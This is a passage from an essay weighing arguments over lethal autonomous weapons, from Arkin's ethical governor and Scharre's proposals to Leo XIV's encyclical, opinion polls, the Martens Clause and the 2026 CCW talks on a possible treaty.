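All of this depends on the first check. The designers openly assume that a robot will be able to tell combatants from civilians and correctly estimate how certain that classification is. If the sensors classify a farmer as a combatant with high certainty, the governor may apply every remaining check correctly and still let the robot kill him. Arkin's *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* calls the work "baby-steps", tested in simulation, and lists recognizing targets and wounded or surrendering soldiers among the unsolved problems.

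The army would also decide what the robot was programmed to refuse. Operators can override some of the rules, and two people acting together can change the ones that encode the laws of war. A conscript, by contrast, can refuse an order even when his entire chain of command wants him to obey.

Arkin does not want armies to deploy such robots yet, and in 2013 he backed Heyns's call for a moratorium. In his contribution to *The Case For Banning Killer Robots* in Communications of the ACM, he wrote that he was "not averse to a ban" if the technology could not reduce civilian casualties. He would confine the robots to narrow missions, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding a demilitarised zone. They would work alongside soldiers, mainly in wars between states, where they would meet fewer civilians.

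Arkin and the Holy See both want a pause, but they disagree about what should end it. Arkin would lift it if research showed that robots protected civilians better than soldiers do. The Holy See wants a treaty that would outlaw robots that clear rooms of enemy fighters, however well the robots performed.

### What real weapons have shown

To test Arkin's prediction, researchers would have to compare machines with soldiers in similar conditions by how many civilians they wrongly kill per attack. The best-known claims from Ukraine don't make that comparison. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker said that its Scout drone had carried out autonomous attacks on a small scale. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, pointed out in *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare* (2024) that nobody had independently verified this.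 He told the podcast 80,000 Hours that people were still controlling most of Ukraine's drones remotely.

Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation had raised the success rate of Ukrainian drone attacks from 10–20% to about 70–80%. That matters a great deal to an army whose enemy keeps jamming its radio links. But the rate only measures how often drones reach their targets, so it doesn't show whether they hit the right people.

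Older defensive weapons have a longer record, which includes some bad mistakes. Patriot air-defence batteries, which have an automatic mode, shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

Having a person make the decision does not prevent disasters either. During the American and Israeli war on Iran in 2026, the US military used AI to help choose targets, and one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), press reports citing US officials attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November. This was a failure of AI-assisted targeting in which people made the decisions, so it does not show how an autonomous weapon would have performed.

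### Fewer mistakes per attack, but more attacks

Even if Arkin is right about accuracy, more civilians could die. Suppose, with invented figures, that soldiers wrongly kill 5 civilians in every 100 attacks and machines would wrongly kill 2. If the army replaced its soldiers with machines and still made 100 attacks, it would spare 3 civilians. But if the machines were cheap and put none of the army's own people at risk, the army might attack 300 times. The machines would then wrongly kill 6 civilians, one more than the soldiers did.

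The break-even point is 250 attacks, because the soldiers' error rate is 2.5 times the machine's. If attacks increase by more than that factor, the machine's advantage disappears. The calculation also leaves out enemy soldiers' deaths. If each attack killed as many enemy soldiers as before, three times as many would die.

The Holy See's claim that autonomy makes war easier to start is partly a claim about how much the number of attacks would grow. A remotely piloted drone already keeps the attacker's soldiers out of danger, but it needs an operator. Without the need for operators, an army could launch far more drones at once, and Scharre warns of "massive hordes" that could kill thousands of people at a time. This makes an increase in attacks plausible, but we can't infer from it alone whether they would rise by a fifth or tenfold.

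Nathan Wood (2022), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Force Short of War*, argues instead that autonomous weapons could give governments an alternative to war and make their opponents less likely to start one. If a dozen robot strikes replaced an invasion, far fewer people would probably die. But a government that would otherwise have done nothing could also order such strikes.

Arkin lists the objection that autonomous weapons would make it easier to go to war among those he believes he can answer. His main comparison does not address it, because he compares a robot with a soldier in the same attack, and the objection is about attacks that would not otherwise happen. Some of these extra attacks may be justified. A country that uses autonomous drones to triple its strikes on an invading army has not made it easier to start a war. The Holy See's claim is therefore a reasonable warning about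 governments deciding whether to go to war, but a weaker reason to deny these weapons to a country already under attack.

### The girl with the radio

Scharre often tells a story from his time in Afghanistan, which also opens his book *Army of None*. As he told it in Carnegie Council's *Army of None* (2018), he was with a sniper team on a mountaintop near the Pakistani border when a girl of five or six came out of a village with some goats. She walked in a long circle around the soldiers, looking at them, and they later realised that she had been reporting their position by radio. Taliban fighters arrived soon afterwards. When the team discussed what to do if this happened again, they considered searching the person for a radio, but nobody suggested shooting the girl.

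Scharre says it would have been legal to shoot her, since she was scouting for the enemy and the laws of war set no minimum age for combatants. He thinks it would also have been wrong, and concludes that a machine programmed to comply with those laws "would have killed this little girl". That goes a little too far, because on his own reading the law allowed soldiers to shoot her but did not oblige them to. Arkin's governor would have held fire unless the rules of engagement required the robot to attack enemy scouts, and a careful programmer could forbid it to shoot children at all. But somebody would have to anticipate a case like the girl with the radio and write a rule for it, which Scharre's team did not need.

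Scharre considers attempts to ban every autonomous weapon "likely futile". He points out that an autonomous vessel hunting submarines is unlikely to mistake a school for one, though it might sink a submarine from its own side. On land, an algorithm would struggle to tell a combatant from a farmer holding a rifle to protect his fields. Scharre would therefore have governments ban autonomous weapons that target people and regulate the others. Whoever authorised an attack would need to know enough about the target, the weapon and the surroundings to judge whether it was lawful, and the attack would be limited in area and duration. The Red Cross wants something similar, but Scharre bases his proposal on weighing the likely harm against the military value, not on dignity.

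Deane-Peter Baker, a military ethicist at the University of New South Wales in Canberra, is more sceptical of the case for a ban. In *Should We Ban Killer Robots*, Baker (2022) sets aside science fiction and compares these weapons with mercenaries and with animals trained for war. Armies have long used fighters whose loyalty was uncertain and dogs that know nothing about the law, so the comparison makes autonomy look less new. But a handler usually releases a dog at someone he can see. Scharre similarly distinguishes a police dog chasing a suspect from a stray that attacks whomever it likes.

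In UNSW's *Should we ban killer robots* (2022), Baker sets out the usual arguments for the weapons, which he attributes to "proponents", including that they can do dangerous jobs in place of soldiers and that a ban would not stop malign governments or groups. He speaks more for himself in The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018). He finds it easier to imagine an autonomous weapon acting lawfully when it defends a ship against enemy aircraft than when it picks out fighters in a crowded city, and he wants rules realistic enough for self-interested states to obey. He also expects armies to prefer weapons that can switch between remote and autonomous control, so outsiders might be unable to tell after a death whether a person or a machine had chosen the victim. Baker calls this awkward for the dignity objection, but it is at least as good an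 argument for Leo XIV's demand that investigators be able to reconstruct every decision.

### What the Pentagon allows

The US Defense Department does not require a person to approve every strike. Its 2012 Directive 3000.09 says autonomous weapons should allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The department kept that standard in its 2023 revision. Sauer, in *Stopping Killer Robots*, notes that the 2012 text leaves open what "appropriate" means. American officers often talk about keeping a human "in the loop", but Scharre says this is not official policy.

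Some flexibility makes sense. For a gun that shoots down missiles, it may be enough that an officer decides when to turn on the automatic mode, but an attack on a building calls for much more human involvement. The directive also requires senior officials to review many new autonomous weapons before the military develops and fields them. But the department interprets and enforces the standard itself, so outsiders have to trust its judgment about its own weapons.

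The United States also made a humanitarian case in a 2018 working paper for the CCW. It argued that automation could help munitions deactivate themselves, make commanders more aware of nearby civilians, and reduce the need for soldiers to fire immediately in self-defence. These aims are sensible, but most do not require a machine to choose the target.

The department's AI strategy of January 2026 called for much faster adoption of AI. It also told officials to put "any lawful use" terms in contracts with AI suppliers, so that suppliers could not forbid lawful uses. These terms do not settle how much human judgment an attack needs.

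### Leo XIV's reply, and the Christians who disagree

Leo XIV responds to hopes like Arkin's in paragraph 198 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, which discusses "artificial moral agents", machines that would supposedly make moral decisions themselves. The Vatican's argument about conscience applies to these machines too, however well they follow the rules. But the paragraph ends by allowing that developers may build sound values into AI systems.

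That allowance leaves room for much of what Arkin wants. A governor could veto a strike that a human had ordered without being able to start one, and Arkin himself has suggested software that gives soldiers ethical advice. A remotely controlled robot also has no life to protect and can carry better sensors. It would be slower than an autonomous one, it might fail when the enemy jammed its radio link, and its operator could still be angry or careless. The first two drawbacks are mainly military. Only the third bears directly on cruelty, and a veto might prevent some of it. Arkin would need to show that taking the operator out of the decision saves civilians whom a remotely controlled robot with a governor would not.

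Other Christians are more open to AI in war. In 2019 the Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, published an evangelical statement of principles on AI. Its article on war accepts that AI may reduce the loss of life and protect noncombatants. It requires "human oversight or review" of any lethal action that AI carries out or substantially enables, and says that people cannot delegate moral culpability to a machine. Leo could agree with most of this, but "review" might permit a check after the attack, and he demands human control over the decision itself.

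Theologians who argue directly for weapons that choose their own targets are harder to find. Gregory Reichberg and Henrik Syse, philosophers who work on the just war tradition, discuss Arkin's kind of argument in *Applying AI on the Battlefield* (2021), a chapter in a book that grew out of a conference at the Vatican. They survey the case for autonomy more than they make it. They also raise the objections that emotions help people judge well and that military honour depends on sharing risk, and they end by asking what virtues soldiers will need when they work with AI. The Anglican theologian Nigel Biggar seems more willing to accept some autonomy. In *An Ethic of Military Uses of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he asks how much autonomy to grant a machine and what risk of technical error to accept, treating both as matters of degree.

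Catholics have also argued about paragraph 192 of the encyclical, in which Leo calls just war theory "outdated". The objection is understandable, because the Church's own Catechism lists strict conditions for defending a country by force and identifies them with the just war doctrine. A few paragraphs later, Leo himself relies on two of the tradition's ideas, legitimate defence and force as a last resort. But this dispute is about how Catholics should judge wars, and some of those who object to the sentence agree with the pope about autonomous weapons. They can do so on just war grounds, since the tradition forbids soldiers to attack the innocent and a machine may be unable to identify them.

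## Does public conscience require a ban, and could a treaty work?

Campaigners also have a legal argument that doesn't depend on what dignity is or how often a robot would shoot the wrong person. It starts from the Martens Clause, named after Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate to the Hague peace conference of 1899. When the great powers and the smaller states there could not agree on how to treat civilians who took up arms against an occupying army, Martens proposed a compromise that gave people some protection even in situations the treaty did not cover. Under the modern version, in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, people in those situations remain protected by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The preamble to the CCW contains similar words.

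Human Rights Watch, which helped to found the Stop Killer Robots coalition, made this argument in "Heed the Call", a 2018 report written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. The group argues that the Martens Clause applies because no treaty deals specifically with fully autonomous weapons. It says the weapons would offend against humanity, which is mostly the dignity argument, and against public conscience, because so many citizens, scientists, religious leaders and governments object to them. The appeal to conscience goes beyond the dignity argument by making widespread moral opposition a legal reason to prohibit a weapon, whether or not philosophers can say exactly what is wrong with it.

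Lawyers disagree about how much the Martens Clause can do. On the narrowest reading, it only confirms that customary law still applies where a treaty has a gap. On the broadest, public conscience could make a weapon illegal by itself. The International Court of Justice cited the clause in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons and still could not decide whether a state whose survival was at stake might lawfully use them. Decades of protest against the hydrogen bomb had not been enough to settle that question, so opposition to autonomous weapons is unlikely to outlaw them without a treaty. The clause is more useful as a reason for governments to negotiate one.

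### Laureates and opinion polls

In May 2014 more than 20 winners of the Nobel Peace Prize, some of them organisations, endorsed the call for a pre-emptive ban. One was Jody Williams, who had won the prize for the campaign against landmines. In September 2025 another peace laureate, the journalist Maria Ressa, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a broader appeal for governments to agree on limits for AI by the end of 2026. It included lethal autonomous weapons as one example of what they might prohibit. The signatories are distinguished, but several had spent their careers on disarmament, so their agreement is weak evidence of public opinion.

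The opinion polls are better evidence. In December 2018 the polling firm Ipsos, commissioned by the campaign, surveyed nearly 19,000 people online in 26 countries. It told them that the UN was reviewing weapons that, unlike current drones, could select and attack targets without human intervention, and asked how they felt about using them in war. Some 61% were opposed, 22% were in favour and 17% were unsure. Opposition reached 78% in Turkey and was 60% in China, 59% in Russia and 52% in the United States, but in India about half were in favour. Ipsos repeated the survey in 28 countries at the end of 2020 and got almost the same overall result.

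Ipsos also asked the opponents in 2018 what worried them. Two-thirds chose the answer that the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill, and 54% chose a lack of accountability. Since opponents made up 61% of those surveyed, about 40% of all respondents, a minority, chose the moral objection that the Holy See puts at the centre of its case. The online samples in countries such as India were also richer and more urban than the population. Both surveys predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which may have changed some minds in Europe.

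### When the question mentions soldiers and mistakes

Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist who later worked on autonomy policy at the Pentagon, suspected that people were judging these weapons "in a vacuum". His paper "Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate" (2016) reports two experiments in which Americans read different scenarios before giving their views. They were significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons if other countries or armed groups were doing so, and much more willing to use them if that would protect American troops. Horowitz concluded that campaigners should be modest in their claims about what the public conscience forbids.

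Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka, researchers in Prague, asked Americans to compare a remotely piloted drone with an autonomous one for the same strike. Respondents preferred the piloted drone when both were equally likely to hit the wrong target, but support for the autonomous drone rose considerably when it was less likely to do so.

Horowitz's results weaken the campaign's case less than they first seem to. Many people would also approve of torture if it might save their own soldiers, and few lawyers think this weakens the case for the treaty against torture. Such treaties are meant partly to hold when people are frightened. The Prague experiments are a harder problem for the campaign, because a lower risk of killing the wrong person is a moral reason for accepting these weapons, not a selfish one. They suggest that many people who dislike the weapons want a human to decide,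 other things being equal, but would give that up to spare enough innocent people. This view is closer to Arkin's than to Leo XIV's.

### How much a majority counts

Majorities have been wrong about slavery and about public executions, so a poll cannot prove that a weapon is immoral. Agreement is still some evidence when people reach it independently and against their own interests. The Russian and American majorities are impressive because a ban would require their own armies to give up weapons.

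Agreement among religious leaders should also count for less because their views are not independent. Their organizations have worked with the same campaigners, and some of them have signed the same texts, although the Holy See and the World Council of Churches differ on many doctrines and interfaith declarations include people who share neither body's doctrines. They also have no special knowledge of error rates or of how to enforce a treaty. But they have a long tradition of thinking about when it is permissible to kill, which gives a non-believer good reason to hear their arguments, though not to defer to them. Catholics have a further reason in the pope's teaching authority, but that authority does not depend on how many people agree with him, and on Leo's view his claim would be just as true if 60% of the world rejected it.

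The stronger argument for heeding public opinion is democratic. Armies kill in their citizens' name, so citizens are entitled to a say in how they do it. This supports taking a treaty seriously, but the views of voters who would accept a more accurate machine count equally.

### The lawyers who would rely on existing rules

Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors, argued in "Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems" (2013) that a ban would be unworkable, and wrong because it might forbid weapons that kill fewer civilians. Michael Schmitt, a former US Air Force lawyer, published a more technical reply to Human Rights Watch that year.

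Schmitt distinguishes a weapon that is unlawful in itself from a lawful weapon that someone uses unlawfully. A weapon is unlawful in itself if nobody could aim it at a specific military target or limit its effects, or if it causes needless suffering. An autonomous weapon that cannot recognise civilians might still be lawful in a tank battle in an empty desert, or on the high seas. Existing rules would already make it a crime to use that weapon in a town. The 1977 protocol also obliges its parties to check whether each new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. Schmitt thinks the Martens Clause now has little effect, because it applies to matters that treaties don't cover, and treaties now regulate attacks in detail.

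He seems right that autonomy alone does not make a weapon illegal, but that does not show that the existing rules are enough. Each government reviews its own weapons, usually in secret, and only a minority are known to have a regular procedure. Reviewers may also find a weapon lawful in the desert without specifying for commanders how large an area it may search, or for how long. The Red Cross wants a treaty to set those limits.

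Anderson and Waxman add that weapons become autonomous gradually. As combat speeds up, armies hand one function after another to software, and there may be no clear point at which a weapon becomes autonomous. This is a serious problem for a ban on all autonomous weapons, but less so for a treaty that prohibits using them against people and restricts other uses, because drafters can limit the types of target and how long and over what area a weapon may operate, even if they cannot define autonomy precisely.

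Their remaining objection is that governments that obey the law would give up an advantage to those that don't. Any arms treaty faces this problem, but it is worse here because compliance is harder to check. An inspector can count missiles or dig up a mine, but a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may differ only in their software, so cheating would be easy to hide. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, told NPR that even individuals and criminal groups can buy or build some autonomous weapons. She meant this as a reason to act quickly, but it also means that a treaty could not rely on controlling a few factories, as nuclear agreements can. Requiring armies to keep records of each attack, as Leo XIV wants, would help only if they let outsiders read them.

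### Blinding lasers and landmines

The campaign's favourite precedent is the 1995 CCW protocol on blinding lasers, which Tomasi also cited in 2014 as an example of early action. Governments agreed to it after the Red Cross and others argued that deliberately blinding soldiers was abhorrent. The protocol also helps to answer Anderson and Waxman, because it prohibits one use of a common technology and has largely held. Armies use lasers for many purposes, and the protocol bans only lasers designed to blind people permanently. A laser rangefinder remains legal, even though it might damage someone's eyes by accident.

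They also gave up very little, since an army has many other ways to stop a soldier. Autonomy is already valuable to drone crews in Ukraine, so governments will be much slower to renounce it.

Landmines are a closer comparison because armies relied on them. When CCW negotiations produced only weak limits in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate elsewhere, and they agreed on a complete ban on anti-personnel mines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined. Even so, the legal trade in these mines almost stopped, and recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell by more than half over about the next 15 years before rising again.

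Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they would leave the landmine ban, and their withdrawals had taken effect by late February 2026. They cited the threat from Russia, which had never accepted the ban. Ukraine said it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty does not provide for that. Anderson and Waxman could fairly take this as support, since the countries that left were those most exposed to a neighbour that had not signed. It also matches Horowitz's finding that people favour a weapon more when they expect an enemy to have it. But about 160 states remain in the treaty, and a rule that most governments have kept for more than 25 years has done a lot of good, even if some abandon it when they feel threatened.

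### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Governments went into the CCW's review conference on 16 November 2026 with two main proposals for negotiating a treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

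Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and refused to admit observers, including the European Union. The other delegations carried on in informal sessions to get around its veto. The United States then proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Politico report in which two EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol.

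The fullest account of the last two days comes from Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. It appeared in a newsletter published by Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, so its judgments are partisan, but it gives the successive drafts in useful detail:

1. By Thursday evening, delegates had put the main parts of Schialer's proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed text. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".
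2. On Friday afternoon the text provided for a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone seemed to understand. Overnight this shrank to "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".
3. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
4. Russia reportedly rejected both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m. "elaborate" had replaced the first phrase, and the second had gone.

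Delegates said quietly that the Russians had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that supporters of a treaty gave way because they were afraid of leaving with nothing.

The mandate they adopted asks a group of government experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" under international humanitarian law and to report in 2028. It neither mentions nor excludes legally binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" while conceding that the glass might be half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, was also pleased. Human Rights Watch called the outcome disappointing, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026).

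Earlier mandates give some support to both reactions. The word "elaborate" had already appeared in 2021, when the parties told their experts to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025), and the experts agreed on those elements in September 2026. The task has grown from measures to elements to an instrument, but this took five years, and Russia or the United States can still block the result in 2028.

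### How many governments wanted binding rules?

Published figures for the treaty's supporters differ because sources count different things. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the most exact figure for the conference, a midweek tally. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report, gives "around 100", probably the same group rounded up. Before the conference, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) and a Stop Killer Robots briefing (2026) counted governments willing to negotiate on the experts' draft.

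The figure of 130 is the easiest to misread. In September, AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that "nearly 130" countries had agreed on a text. That was every party to the CCW, including Russia and the United States, and they had not agreed to a treaty. Campaigners keep a separate worldwide tally of governments that have ever endorsed a binding instrument. The tally had passed 120 by 2025, but it includes states outside the CCW.

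| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 42 | States that said in September 2025 that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations (Automated Decision Research) |
| Over 70 | States that had said they were ready to negotiate on it by August 2026, 66 of them CCW parties (Stop Killer Robots) |
| 98 | States supporting a binding instrument halfway through the conference (Stop Killer Robots) |
| 128 | All CCW parties, whether or not they want binding rules (AFP) |
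| 163 | States that voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on 29 October 2026 (Løvold) |

Press reports also differ on what the hundred or so governments wanted. Reuters calls it "legally binding rules", while Swissinfo, quoted in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026), calls it a "legally binding ban". Reuters's wording is safer, since many of these governments would prohibit some autonomous weapons and only restrict others.

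### Routes that avoid the veto

In March 2026, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch chairman of the expert talks, warned that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty if the CCW failed, as Le Poidevin reported for Reuters.

One possible forum for a treaty is the General Assembly, where no government has a veto. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on an arms trade treaty, and the Assembly adopted it by vote about a week later. It has been more cautious about autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots complained that its 2025 resolution only encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges". The 163 votes of October 2026 show that most governments want to keep discussing the subject, but some of them would probably vote against starting treaty negotiations without the major military powers.

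The other route is the one Canada took with landmines, where a group of willing governments negotiates a treaty on its own and invites others to join later. They could then write the clear prohibitions that Russia removed in Geneva. The countries that resisted binding rules, including several leading developers of these weapons, would not have to sign. Campaigners hope that a treaty would create a stigma that affects even those who stay out, as the ban on mines did for a time. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons is less encouraging, since no nuclear-armed state has joined it or given up its weapons because of it. An autonomous weapons treaty would have a better chance of following the mine ban's example if it concentrated on weapons that hunt people and let armies keep their defences against missiles and drones.
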